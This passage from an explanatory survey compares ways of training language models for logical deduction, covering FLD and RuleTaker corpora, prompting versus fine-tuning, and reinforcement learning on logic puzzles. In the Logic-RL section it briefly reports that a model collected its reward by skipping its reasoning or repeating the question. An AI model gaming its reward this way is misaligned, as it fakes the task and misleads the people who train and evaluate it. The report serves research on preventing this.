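Axiom training beats RuleTaker training by less than three points overall, but the totals include the corpora that each model trained on. On corpora outside its own family, RuleTaker training added under 5 points to the score of an untrained T5, while axiom training added almost 15. On the Hitachi problems built from axioms, RuleTaker training made almost no difference (54.5 against 54.7 percent).

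The two families also differ in wording and distractors, so this comparison doesn't isolate the choice of rules. Comparing the Hitachi corpora with axioms and with only if-then rules is fairer, because they come from the same program. On the four targets that neither model had trained on, the axiom model averaged 82.1 percent and the if-then model 78.2 percent. This result gives only modest support to the argument from completeness, because Morishita and colleagues ran each experiment once.

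### Why longer proofs failed

The transfer tests used proofs of at most three steps. The weakness of the axioms became clear in a further test with proofs of up to eight steps. The table shows the percentage of correct proofs at several depths.

| Proof depth | Axioms, trained to depth 3 | Axioms, trained to depth 8 | If-then rules, trained to depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6 | 95.9 | 88.7 |
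| 2 | 62.5 | 59.1 | 56.0 |
| 3 | 18.9 | 23.7 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 7.5 | 51.1 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 36.1 |

A model trained on short proofs could still write many longer ones when using if-then rules, but it failed almost completely one step beyond its training when using the axioms. Training on longer proofs barely helped, so the lack of long examples can't be the main cause of the failure.

Morishita and colleagues explain the difference with a rough estimate. If a prover can choose among A rules at each level of a proof, and the proof has depth d, the number of possible proof patterns grows as

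A × A × ... × A = Aᵈ

A is 2 for the if-then rules and about 10 for the axioms. At depth 4, that gives 16 patterns for the if-then rules and about 10,000 for the axioms. At depth 8, it gives 256 and about 100 million.

The estimate gets the direction right, but it doesn't predict accuracy very well. Axiom proofs of depth 2 have about 100 possible patterns, and the model got 62.5 percent of these proofs right. If-then proofs of depth 7 have 128 possible patterns, but the model trained to depth 3 got 38.7 percent of these proofs right. The formula counts rules but not the facts a model might apply them to, so it leaves out the effect of distractors. It also uses the same number of options at every level, although the available facts usually rule some out.

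The scoring may also exaggerate the collapse. As Morishita and colleagues describe the task, the model has to find the one proof that the program built, so a different valid proof might be marked wrong. Longer proofs allow more such alternatives.

Morishita and colleagues suggest adding a better search method, much as *LAMBADA* and similar systems did for prompted models. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) instead narrows the goal of fine-tuning to two tasks, choosing premises and proof by contradiction. Any improvement in general reasoning would be a side effect.

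### Which skills improved

FLD's program has separate settings for the complexity of formulas, the number of distractors and the variety of wording. Morishita and colleagues could therefore train one model with a feature and another without it, and then test both on problems that had it. These are the percentages of correct proofs:

| Feature of the test problems | No deduction corpus | Trained without the feature | Trained with the feature |
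|---|---|---|---|
| Complex formulas | 31.0 | 46.0 | 66.8 |
| Distractors | 31.0 | 56.7 | 66.8 |
| Varied wording | 24.8 | 65.3 | 66.4 |

Practice with complex formulas made the largest difference. In these problems, a premise might combine "not", "and" and "or", as the baggage rule does with its weight limit and exception for gold status. Morishita and colleagues think that ordinary text rarely spells out what these words imply, for example that "A or B" does not establish B. They give a similar reason for the distractors, which is that writers tend to leave out irrelevant facts, so a model gets little practice at ignoring them.

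Varied wording added only about one point. The plain version had one template per formula and a vocabulary of 100 words for each part of speech, while the varied version had up to five templates and 5,000 words. T5 had presumably learned from ordinary text that "A leads to B" can mean "if A, then B". It was also given 300 problems in the new wording before the test, which may have been enough to close a small gap.

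Even the varied version consists of sentences from templates. A real tariff might put the fee in a table and the exception in a footnote, and this experiment does not show how well a model would handle that.

### Science questions with human-written proofs

The Hitachi group used EntailmentBank for a more realistic test. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) describes how trained annotators built this dataset by writing proofs for 1,840 school science questions. The work took about 600 hours, and the average proof has 3.2 steps. Each step only has to reach a conclusion that "a person would typically infer", which is a looser standard than deduction.

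One of the proofs concludes that rocks cannot form fossils. Its premises are that fossils form from the remains of living things and that rock is a nonliving thing. Most readers would accept this, but a logician would ask for another premise, to the effect that nothing nonliving can be the remains of something that once lived. (A seashell might make that premise hard to defend.)

EntailmentBank has three tasks. In the first, the model receives only the facts that the proof needs. The second adds 15 to 20 distractors. In the third, a search program picks 25 facts that look relevant from a large collection of science facts, and the model works from those. Morishita and colleagues trained T5-large on a deduction corpus with proofs of up to five steps and then on EntailmentBank's own training questions. The table shows the percentage of test questions for which the whole proof was correct.

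| Task | No deduction corpus | RuleTaker | FLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed facts only | 36.8 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| With distractors | 31.2 | 32.0 | 32.6 |
| Search in a large collection | 6.2 | 8.2 | 8.3 |

The test set has 340 questions, so the gains from FLD are about eight, five and seven more correct proofs. These are averages over six runs, with a reported margin of around one point either way. The gain on the second task is therefore doubtful, although all three differences are positive.

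In the fossil example, the model without deduction training picked the wrong second premise, a definition of the word "cannot". The model trained on FLD chose the fact about rock. Morishita and colleagues present several similar corrections, in which the trained model found a premise that the other model had missed or no longer drew a conclusion stronger than its premises supported. They chose these cases to illustrate the gains, so the cases don't show how often such corrections happened.

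FLD did no better here than RuleTaker, despite its wider range of rules. The collapse with depth fits the group's suspicion that science proofs take larger steps than their model could build from the axioms. But they didn't test this directly, for instance by splitting those proofs into smaller steps.

A simpler possibility is that most of the gain comes from practice in selecting premises and writing a proof in the required format, which both corpora provide. If so, a search method that made long axiom proofs possible would do little to improve performance on EntailmentBank.

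### Statistical shortcuts

A more basic objection is that a model can score well on a deduction corpus without learning to deduce. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this with BERT, a transformer similar to RoBERTa, on a simplified form of RuleTaker's task. Each problem contains facts and if-then rules about one person, such as "If smart and cautious, sad", and the model must decide whether a given adjective follows.

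They first set BERT's weights by hand to prove that it could solve the task. Each layer after the first carried out one round of deduction, and the model solved every problem up to depth 10. Since the network is able to carry out the method, any failure after training would mean that it had not learned it.

Next, they generated training problems with two programs. One picked facts and rules at random and then computed what followed. The other first chose which adjectives would be true and then generated facts and rules to match. Both programs can produce every possible problem, but with different frequencies. A model that had learned to deduce should do equally well on problems from either program.

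BERT generalized poorly between two kinds of deduction problems, each generated by a different program. When trained on the first kind, it scored 95.5 percent on depth-6 problems of that kind but 57.3 percent on those of the second. When trained on the second kind, it scored 99.9 percent on depth-2 problems of that kind but 53.0 percent on those of the first. Training on a mixture produced high scores on both, but accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2 percent on problems from a slightly modified version of the second program.

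Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to a simple cue, the number of rules. Adding a rule can never undo a proof, so the more rules a problem has, the more likely any given statement is to follow. Among problems of the first kind with 80 rules, 92.7 percent had the answer "true". A model could exploit this by answering "true" whenever there are many rules, without reading them.

When Zhang and colleagues balanced the training data so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer for most problems, accuracy on depth-6 problems of the second kind rose from 57.3 to 68.1 percent. This shows that the cue had hurt accuracy, but removing it wasn't enough. Other cues include the number of facts and the average length of the rules, and combinations of cues predict the answer even better. Balancing the data for just one value of the number of facts would take at least 5.5 times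 as many problems, and for one combination of three cues at least 55.6 times as many. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can remove all such cues, because the cues come from logic itself and not from careless design.

An important limit of their experiment is that BERT gave a label in a single pass and wrote no steps. The number of rules may help a model guess "true", but it doesn't show which premises to combine. A corpus that requires proofs is therefore harder to solve by shortcuts.

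### Can better design prevent them?

FLD makes guessing harder by requiring a proof as well as a label. Its distractors resemble the real premises, so a model that picks whichever rule shares a few words with the hypothesis may pick the wrong one. The three labels are also equally common, so always giving the same answer has no advantage.

The problems still seem to contain cues to their labels. At depth 4, the model trained on axiom proofs of up to three steps labelled 79.5 percent of the problems correctly but got only 1.4 percent of the proofs right. A T5 fine-tuned only on the 300 adjustment problems labelled 76.7 percent correctly without producing a single correct proof. Strict proof scoring is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. One cue may come from how the program makes "disproved" problems, since an extra "not" at the front of a hypothesis could give the label away. Morishita and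 colleagues don't report a test of this.

In 2024, the group designed a larger successor to FLD, partly to prevent such shortcuts. They raised the vocabulary from about 15,000 to 100,000 words and wrote more templates, citing Zhang and colleagues' warning that a model may react only to particular phrases. They also made the distractors more deceptive. A problem with a premise such as "F and G" may now also include F alone, so a model has to notice when a condition is missing, which it fails to do if it charges Ben without checking for gold status.

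These changes address wording and careless use of rules, but not the cue that Zhang and colleagues studied most closely. The program still makes "unknown" problems by removing facts, so these problems are probably slightly shorter on average. Adding a random number of distractors, from 0 to 20, hides much of that difference.

Morishita and colleagues left the training corpora out of their 2024 evaluation because models often overfit to superficial cues in them, which can make scores misleading. Tests from other sources are more informative, since a cue that comes from one program is unlikely to help with problems written by people. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) reports that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, improved by a fairly large 10.2 points on the expert-written problems in FOLIO after fine-tuning on generated problems that combine logic and arithmetic. But models answer FOLIO problems with a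 truth value and not a proof, so part of that gain could come from better guesses.

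## Prompting and fine-tuning compared on the same problems

Fine-tuning on FLD made T5 better at writing proofs, but a much larger model with a good prompt might solve the same problems without that training. Two studies tested both approaches, one in 2023 with GPT-4 and T5, and one in 2025 with a wider range of models.

### Ten examples or 30,000

In the 2023 study, Morishita and colleagues gave GPT-4 and two other large models ten solved FLD problems and an instruction to reason step by step, then tested them on new problems. They repeated this with ten different sets of examples. They instead trained T5 on 30,000 solved problems, going through the whole set about 43 times. The version of T5 they used has about 220 million parameters, far fewer than GPT-4.

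They used two corpora, one with proofs of up to three steps and one with proofs of up to eight. These are the percentages of correct proofs and correct answers:

| Model | Proofs, up to 3 steps | Proofs, up to 8 steps | Answers, up to 3 steps | Answers, up to 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| LongAlpaca-13B, prompted | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.2 | 19.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, prompted | 0.0 | 2.0 | 35.8 | 37.6 |
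| GPT-4, prompted | 12.8 | 3.2 | 52.4 | 49.4 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 75.8 | 44.4 | 91.6 | 72.2 |

T5 scored highest by a wide margin on every measure. On the shorter problems, about a quarter of GPT-4's correct answers came with a correct proof, compared with more than four fifths of T5's. LongAlpaca, an open model with 13 billion parameters, did worse than guessing, probably because it often failed to give a usable label.

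The scores come from a corrected version of the corpus. Some problems in the first version had contradictory proofs, and fixing them raised T5's proof accuracy on the shorter problems from 66.4 to 75.8 percent. The group's results for T5 at each depth used the first version, so they are probably a little too low.

### What GPT-4 got wrong

Morishita and colleagues read GPT-4's proofs and sorted the common errors. Some steps drew a conclusion that did not follow from the facts GPT-4 had chosen, an error they call logical hallucination. Other steps started from distractors. GPT-4 also occasionally misread logical words, especially double negatives such as "it is not true that Ben does not have gold status", and sometimes reached the right answer through a wrong proof.

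GPT-4 seldom answered "unknown", even though that is the correct answer to a third of the problems. A model that never gave that answer could get at most 67 percent of the answers right. If GPT-4 never gave it, its 52.4 percent would mean that it got about 79 percent of the remaining problems right. So a good part of its low score may come from choosing "proved" or "disproved" when the facts support neither.

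Both measures probably favor T5. Proof accuracy may count a valid proof as wrong if it differs from the program's, and T5 had seen 30,000 proofs in the program's style while GPT-4 had seen ten. Answer accuracy avoids this problem, but FLD's labels seem to be partly predictable without a proof, and a model can learn to predict them that way much more easily from 30,000 problems than from ten. Even so, these effects seem very unlikely to explain the whole 39-point gap in answer accuracy. Morishita and colleagues also cite Yang, Deng and Chen (2022), in which large models given a few examples did worse than smaller fine-tuned ones.

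### Four ways to write out a proof

The 2023 comparison changed both the model and the method. In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the same models with and without fine-tuning, using a set of tests they call FineLogic. They chose two small open models that could already follow instructions, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, and compared them with GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

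Their training set had 12,700 problems. Of these, 8,000 were FLD problems with proofs of 0 to 15 steps, 1,500 were "unknown" problems from FLD, and 3,200 were three-step problems from PrOntoQA. They prepared the solutions in four styles and trained a separate copy of each model on each style. Applied to Ben's skis, the styles would look roughly like this:

| Style | First step of the solution |
|---|---|
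| Natural language | "Fact 1 and fact 2: the skis count as a checked item." |
| Structured symbols | Defines a as the skis, S(x) as "x is sports equipment" and C(x) as "x is a checked item"; translates all the facts; derives C(a) from S(a) and S(a) → C(a) |
| Filtered symbols | The same, but without facts that the proof does not need, such as the rule about hard cases |
| Direct symbols | Writes S(a) and S(a) → C(a) without defining the letters, then derives C(a) |

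The real problems are stranger. One asks whether a gingerroot is "not catadromous". Its eight-step solution supposes that a certain wormhole is catadromous, derives a contradiction, drops the supposition and uses another fact to reach the hypothesis. The models were therefore trained on proofs by contradiction. Saparov and colleagues had found that prompted models did not produce such proofs without a demonstration.

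### Results on four benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues tested the models on 1,100 FLD problems with proofs of up to 19 steps and on 500 five-step PrOntoQA problems. They also used two sets that were not in the training data: 390 four- or five-step problems from Multi-LogiEval and the 203 test problems of FOLIO. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Method | FLD | PrOntoQA | Multi-LogiEval | FOLIO |
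|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct | 53.0 | 98.8 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | Step by step | 54.1 | 98.6 | 76.9 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | Few-shot | 58.3 | 99.0 | 84.4 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Direct | 77.2 | 100 | 81.8 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Selection-Inference | 83.8 | 96.0 | 73.1 | 85.2 |
| Llama | Direct | 31.7 | 64.6 | 40.5 | 54.7 |
| Llama | Step by step | 29.3 | 63.8 | 44.6 | 50.7 |
| Llama | Few-shot | 41.0 | 48.9 | 59.4 | 46.5 |
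| Llama | Fine-tuned, natural language | 67.5 | 99.6 | 71.3 | 57.1 |

On FLD, fine-tuning more than doubled Llama's score and raised it well above GPT-4o's. The same training raised Qwen's score from 46.6 to 71.0 percent. Both still scored below R1, which was not fine-tuned on these problems. R1 scored about 77 percent with or without a step-by-step prompt, and 83.8 percent with Selection-Inference, which separates choosing premises from drawing conclusions.

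The step-by-step prompt barely improved the results of any of these models on FLD, but this is weak evidence about whether written reasoning helps. The prompt only adds a final sentence, "Let's analyze this step by step", to the direct prompt, which does not forbid reasoning. Zhou and colleagues suggest that logic questions lead models to reason in steps anyway.

Multi-LogiEval gave the best evidence that the training carried over to new problems. Llama's score rose from 40.5 to 71.3 percent, matching GPT-4o's score when it answered directly. Zhou and colleagues describe this as matching GPT-4o, but GPT-4o scored 13 points higher with a few-shot prompt.

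The gain almost disappeared on FOLIO, where Llama went from 54.7 to 57.1 percent, or about five more correct answers out of 203. A prompt that has the model translate the problem into symbols and plan its proof did slightly better, at 58.8 percent, with no training. Llama's best FOLIO score, 61.7 percent, came from fine-tuning with an older method, LogiPT, which trains a model to imitate a solver. Qwen's best FOLIO score, 69.1 percent, came from a method that left its weights unchanged.

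Other work also suggests that training on proofs may not help much with other tasks. In *Synthetically generated proofs in Propositional Logic and Language Model reasoning performance*, Marchiafava, Sen and Moua fine-tuned models on generated proofs by contradiction and report that better proof writing did not lead to better performance on reasoning tasks in general. *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs* (Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues, 2025) calls it a common finding that even fine-tuned models "fail dramatically on out-of-distribution problems".

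### Accuracy by depth

Zhou and colleagues also split the FLD results by the number of steps in the proof, leaving out the "unknown" problems:

| Model and method | 0–3 | 4–7 | 8–11 | 12–15 | 16–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step | 82.0 | 62.0 | 56.5 | 44.0 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, step by step | 92.0 | 86.0 | 78.0 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Llama, step by step | 41.5 | 32.0 | 29.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
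| Llama, tuned on natural language | 89.5 | 72.5 | 52.0 | 56.5 | 46.0 |
| Llama, tuned on filtered symbols | 72.0 | 73.0 | 67.5 | 72.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen, step by step | 70.5 | 55.5 | 36.5 | 42.5 | 40.5 |
| Qwen, tuned on natural language | 93.5 | 78.5 | 67.5 | 66.5 | 52.5 |

For the two small models, fine-tuning beat the step-by-step prompt at every depth. After training on natural language, both were about as accurate as R1 on proofs of up to three steps. R1 was clearly more accurate from four steps on, and it led by more than 20 points on proofs of 16 to 19 steps, which were longer than any in the training data.

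Zhou and colleagues point out that at this greatest depth, the tuned models still did about as well as GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was right only 46.5 percent of the time, and a coin toss would be right half the time, because all the problems in the table are either proved or disproved.

It is less clear which style of solution works best on long proofs. Zhou and colleagues say in the abstract of the published paper that natural-language training generalizes best to long chains. The depth results in their June 2025 preprint support this for Qwen, but Llama did much better on the longest proofs when trained with filtered symbols. The preprint's figures for Llama are also slightly inconsistent. Even if Llama got every "unknown" problem right, its natural-language results by depth would give an overall score of 66.6 percent, not the reported 67.5, so small differences between styles deserve little weight.

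Subtracting the depth results from the totals gives rough results for the 100 "unknown" problems. R1 apparently got 28 of them right with a direct prompt and 82 with Selection-Inference, while its accuracy on the other 1,000 problems rose only from 82.1 to 84.0 percent. For GPT-4o, by contrast, the step-by-step prompt raised accuracy on provable and disprovable problems from 53.3 to 58.2 percent, but correct "unknown" answers fell from about 50 to 13, so overall accuracy rose by only one point.

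### Whether the steps hold up

Zhou and colleagues also checked the written steps. A step is valid if its conclusion follows from the premises it cites, relevant if a later step uses its conclusion, and atomic if it applies a single deduction rule. The table gives the percentage of solutions in which every step passed.

| Model and method | Every step valid | Every step atomic | Every step relevant |
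|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, tuned on natural language | 40.9 | 13.0 | 8.5 |
| Llama, tuned on structured symbols | 35.0 | 24.7 | 15.4 |
| Llama, few-shot | 4.5 | 1.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen, tuned on natural language | 27.6 | 8.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen, tuned on structured symbols | 35.3 | 19.8 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, few-shot | 13.1 | 5.7 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 7.6 | 4.4 | 56.2 |

The tuned Llama wrote fully valid solutions about three times as often as R1, although R1 gave more correct answers. But the tuned Llama also wrote many steps that didn't help reach the answer, as someone solving Ben's case might by working out that two handlers must lift the skis. GPT-4o wrote fewer unnecessary steps but more invalid ones.

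The language model GPT-4.1-mini judged validity and atomicity. It was over 98 percent accurate on 200 steps that the researchers checked by hand, but even a low error rate adds up over a long solution. If the judge wrongly rejected 2 percent of valid steps, a flawless solution of 15 steps would pass only 74 percent of the time. The test also fails a step that leaves out a premise stated elsewhere in the problem, so R1's 13.1 percent may partly reflect how it cites its premises. A theorem prover would be a stricter judge, and *LogicReward* uses one to reward valid steps during training.

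The atomicity score has a different problem because it doesn't count a sound step as atomic if the step combines several rules. Morishita and colleagues had listed using several rules at once as something a model might need to do in a realistic context. If a single rule has the conditions "checked, overweight, no gold status", a step from those conditions straight to "$100" is atomic. A step from "skis" straight to "$100" is still sound, but it would not count as atomic.

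Zhou and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the small models' internal states to test, among other things, how early in a proof the final answer could be predicted. Fine-tuning barely changed this. For Llama, the classifier could predict the answer 8.0 steps before the end without fine-tuning and 8.5 steps after fine-tuning on natural language. A classifier that identified which steps were currently derivable improved more, from 32.0 to 51.5 percent, but hardly changed for Qwen. Zhou and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly improves how a model generates its steps and does not give it a shortcut to the answer.

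### What a fair comparison needs

Prompted and fine-tuned models both produce a chain of thought. The fine-tuned T5 wrote its proofs one step at a time, and the fine-tuned Llama and Qwen wrote full solutions. The two methods differ in whether the model learned to write the chain of thought from ordinary text and a prompt or from thousands of proofs in one format.

Familiarity with that format raises scores a lot. On Multi-LogiEval, where the only labels are true and false, the untuned Llama scored 40.5 percent with a direct prompt and Qwen scored 37.0. Both scores are below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the models must often have failed to choose either label. Few-shot prompting raised Qwen to 61.3 percent and fine-tuning raised it to 64.3, so examples in the prompt were enough for 24 of the 27 points gained by fine-tuning. For Llama, they were enough for 19 of 31 points on Multi-LogiEval,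 but only 9 of 36 on FLD. The training itself seems to matter most on FLD, which also supplied most of the training problems.

GPT-4o and R1, however, have the advantage of being far larger than the tuned models, and R1 had already learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. When R1 beats a tuned Llama, the result doesn't show that prompting is better than fine-tuning, because nobody fine-tuned R1 on FLD. Each fine-tuning run took about two hours on four graphics processors, so fine-tuning may suit someone who needs a small model for one kind of problem.

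A fairer test would use one model, give its prompted and fine-tuned copies examples in the same format, and draw problems from a source neither copy has seen. It would score proofs with a checker that accepts any valid proof, and report results on "unknown" problems separately. The comparison of prompted and fine-tuned Llama on Multi-LogiEval comes closest. Fine-tuning scored 12 points higher than the few-shot prompt there, but the score covers only answers, not proofs.

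### Scores from 2026

Prompted models have improved on FLD since these studies. In Ling and colleagues' 2026 tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, scored 87.5 percent when it wrote out its reasoning. They left out "unknown" problems and may have used a different mix of depths, so the score is not directly comparable with the tuned Qwen's 71.0. Still, it suggests that the 2023 result, in which GPT-4 solved about half the problems, is a poor guide to what prompting can do now.

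Progress on FOLIO is harder to interpret. In *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents*, Ni, Xiao and Liang (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, on a cleaned version of FOLIO. The model scored 73.9 percent with a step-by-step prompt and 86.7 percent when it translated the problems into code for a solver. Most of the difference came from the 61 false conclusions, of which the model identified only 27 with the prompt and 47 with the solver. However, it could repair its code up to three times when using the solver, but had only one attempt with the prompt.

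The cleaning matters for close results on this benchmark. Ni and colleagues found possible label errors in 1.5 percent of the 203 problems, or about three problems. Llama's gain from fine-tuning was only slightly larger, at five correct answers. Another 39 problems still had unresolved conflicts or translation errors after automatic repair. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) also aims to correct the annotations, using language models to identify the ones people should recheck.

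Subject matter still affects the scores of newer models. *QMFOL* (2026) gave models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, problems with identical logical structures on four topics, and found that accuracy varied with the topic. Fine-tuning on sentences about wormholes and gingerroots deliberately gives a model no practice with any particular subject.

For small models on problems that resemble a deduction corpus, fine-tuning works better than prompting at every depth tested and produces more valid proofs. Large reasoning models that are only prompted outperform small fine-tuned models, especially on proofs of more than three steps. Ben's case is short and about ordinary things, so it looks more like a FOLIO problem than an FLD one. On FOLIO, the choice of model mattered much more than proof training.

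## Training models to write out deductions

Researchers have tried two main ways to combine training on deductions with step-by-step reasoning. One is to fine-tune a model on written proofs and then prompt it to reason in steps. The other is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which the model writes its own reasoning and a program rewards it for a correct final answer.

### A deduction corpus for larger models

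The Hitachi group tried fine-tuning first. Their 2024 method, Additional Logic Training, uses FLDx2, the larger successor to their 2023 corpus. The model receives a set of facts and a hypothesis, and learns to write the proof and the label. It isn't trained to predict the facts, since that would teach it to make up facts.

Morishita and colleagues built the corpus on four design principles:

| Principle | What it should teach | How FLDx2 applies it |
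|---|---|---|
| Unknown facts | A rule works whatever its subject | Random content from about 100,000 words |
| Illogical reasoning | When a conclusion does not follow | Distractors with one condition missing or added |
| Diverse rules | Many kinds of deduction, long and short | About 50 rules, in proofs of up to eight steps |
| Diverse wording | The same logic in different sentences | Dozens of phrasings per formula |

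The 2023 corpus had 13 rules, all of them axioms. The new corpus adds common shortcuts, such as the rule that joins two conditionals, so an eight-step proof can reach conclusions that would take more steps using only the axioms.

The group trained Meta's Llama-3.1, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 100,000 of these problems in a single pass. They then tested the models on 31 benchmarks, mostly with five worked examples in the prompt. These are average scores for the 70-billion-parameter model:

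| Benchmarks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 57.4 | 66.1 |
| Mathematics | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| Coding | 46.2 | 52.4 |
| Natural language inference | 73.7 | 76.1 |
| Other, mostly common sense and science | 67.7 | 68.5 |
| All | 60.0 | 64.4 |

Most of this gain was possible without the new design. Training on the 2023 corpus raised the overall score to 64.2, and training on RuleTaker, which has two if-then rules, raised it to 62.7. The group also trained the smaller Llama on versions of FLDx2 that each lacked one feature. The model's logic score fell from 52.2 to 49.9 without distractors and to 50.4 with only if-then rules. It stayed at 52.2 with a vocabulary of 100 words or a single phrasing per formula.

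Of these areas, natural language inference is the most relevant to Ben's skis. The task is to judge whether one sentence supports another, which often requires an unstated premise. In one problem, a woman is dancing with her partner, and the model must judge whether a woman is moving. The larger Llama got this wrong before the training and right afterwards. Morishita and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the model had combined its existing knowledge with its new skill in deduction.

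But the example comes from the SNLI benchmark, where the model's total score fell from 82.6 to 82.3, so the training must have broken about as many SNLI problems as it fixed. The gains came from other benchmarks in the group, such as HELP, where the score rose from 45.8 to 51.3.

### Protecting what the model already knew

Training on a hundred thousand problems about invented things could make a model forget what it knows about real ones. To prevent this, the group used Recall Adam, a variant of a standard training algorithm that penalises large changes to the model's original weights. They call this protection critically important.

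Their evidence comes from PARARULE-Plus, a different corpus that resembles RuleTaker. They don't report any run on FLDx2 without the protection. The table shows the smaller Llama's scores, including some on BBH, a suite of 23 varied reasoning tasks.

| Test | Before training | Trained with Recall Adam | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 47.9 | 48.1 | 43.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 65.3 | 65.3 | 64.9 |
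| BBH, three examples, answer only | 44.9 | 44.9 | 40.5 |
| BBH, three examples, written reasoning | 61.9 | 61.8 | 47.0 |
| BBH, no examples, written reasoning | 36.5 | 36.4 | 6.3 |

Without protection, the model ended up worse than it started. The larger Llama's overall score also fell, from 60.0 to 58.8.

Morishita and colleagues suggest that invented facts displaced real ones. That explanation doesn't fit the smaller model's results well, because its score on MMLU, which depends heavily on knowledge, hardly changed. Its score collapsed when it had to write out its own reasoning, especially with no example to follow. Training seems to have weakened the model's tendency to reason in ordinary prose more than its knowledge of facts.

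### Do the gains add up?

The group tested the same models on BBH with and without written reasoning, so the scores can be used to check directly the idea of combining training with prompting. With three examples in the prompt, training on FLDx2 raised the larger Llama's score from 60.4 to 65.4 percent when it gave only answers, and from 82.1 to 83.6 percent when it reasoned first. With no examples, training raised the score from 6.5 to 11.4 percent for answers alone and from 50.1 to 60.8 percent with reasoning.

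If the two methods were independent, the gain from using both would equal the sum of the separate gains. The table compares the actual combined gain with this sum, in percentage points.

| Model and prompt | Training alone | Written reasoning alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, three examples | 5.0 | 21.7 | 26.7 | 23.2 |
| 70B, no examples | 4.9 | 43.6 | 48.5 | 54.3 |
| 8B, three examples | 1.6 | 17.0 | 18.6 | 20.4 |
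| 8B, no examples | 3.1 | 28.3 | 31.4 | 30.5 |

The gains from training and from written reasoning roughly add up. The combined gain was somewhat larger than the sum of the separate gains in two cases and somewhat smaller in two, with no clear pattern by model or prompt. In every row, written reasoning contributed at least four times as much as training.

The strongest apparent support for a combination is the 10.7 points that training added to the larger model's score for reasoning without examples. About nine of those points didn't need the wider range of rules, since RuleTaker training raised the same score to 59.2. The very low scores for answers alone also suggest that the model often failed to answer in a form the scoring program could read. Practice at writing steps and then a label might help with that, regardless of what the model learns about logic.

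BBH also doesn't test whether a model can apply a tariff with exceptions. The results show that a model can keep the benefit of a step-by-step prompt after training on proofs, which was not obvious given the outcome without Recall Adam.

### One update of reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning needs a written proof for every problem. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards needs only the right answer and a program that can recognise it. Suppose we train a model on Ben's case and have it answer the question eight times:

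| What the model writes | Answers | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skis are a checked item, overweight, no gold status, so $100 | 2 | 1 | +1.73 |
| The rules never mention skis, so $0 | 4 | 0 | −0.58 |
| $100 for each kilogram over the limit, so $300 | 2 | 0 | −0.58 |

A program compares each answer with $100 and gives a reward of 1 or 0. It then works out how much better or worse each answer did than the group:

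advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives the figures in the last column. The update changes the weights to make every token in the two correct answers more likely and every token in the other six less likely. The training method also caps how much a single update can gain by changing any token's probability.

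This training raises p(r | x) in the earlier formula for p(a | x) when the line of reasoning r leads to the right answer. Voting over many samples uses the same agreement between correct lines of reasoning but does not change the model. After the training update, a single sample is more likely to be right.

If all eight answers were right, or all eight wrong, they would get the same reward and the model would learn nothing from the problem. The method also doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within an answer, so if a correct answer includes a useless line about two handlers lifting the skis, that line becomes more likely too.

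### Training on logic puzzles

An early test of this approach on deduction used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Solving such a puzzle usually means making an assumption and showing that it leads to a contradiction. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave whose statement was true, which is impossible. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

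In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 of these puzzles, each with three to seven people. Its average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people rose from 19 to 89 percent. On puzzles with eight people, more than in any it had trained on, accuracy rose from 1 to 67 percent. The model's answers also grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000, although its training included no examples of longer answers.

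The model sometimes earned the reward without reasoning, either by skipping the reasoning or by repeating the question in its place. To prevent this, Xie and colleagues added a separate reward for the correct format and repeatedly tightened its rules. After training, the model's score was 125 percent higher on AIME and 38 percent higher on AMC, two American mathematics competitions. These increases are relative, and the AIME score was probably low to begin with.

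*SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) widened the training material to 35 kinds of task, including Sudoku and ciphers, each with its own checking program. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on these tasks scored 25.5 percent on BBEH, a harder successor to BBH, compared with 17.5 percent for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same model. The 7-billion-parameter model did worse than Alibaba's version, scoring 8.0 percent against 12.4. Some of the training tasks came from BBH and BBEH, though Liu and colleagues found no identical problems.

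### Depth, logic and the cost of training

These puzzle sets give little control over proof depth. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ScaleLogic, a generator that sets proof depth and the range of logical words separately.

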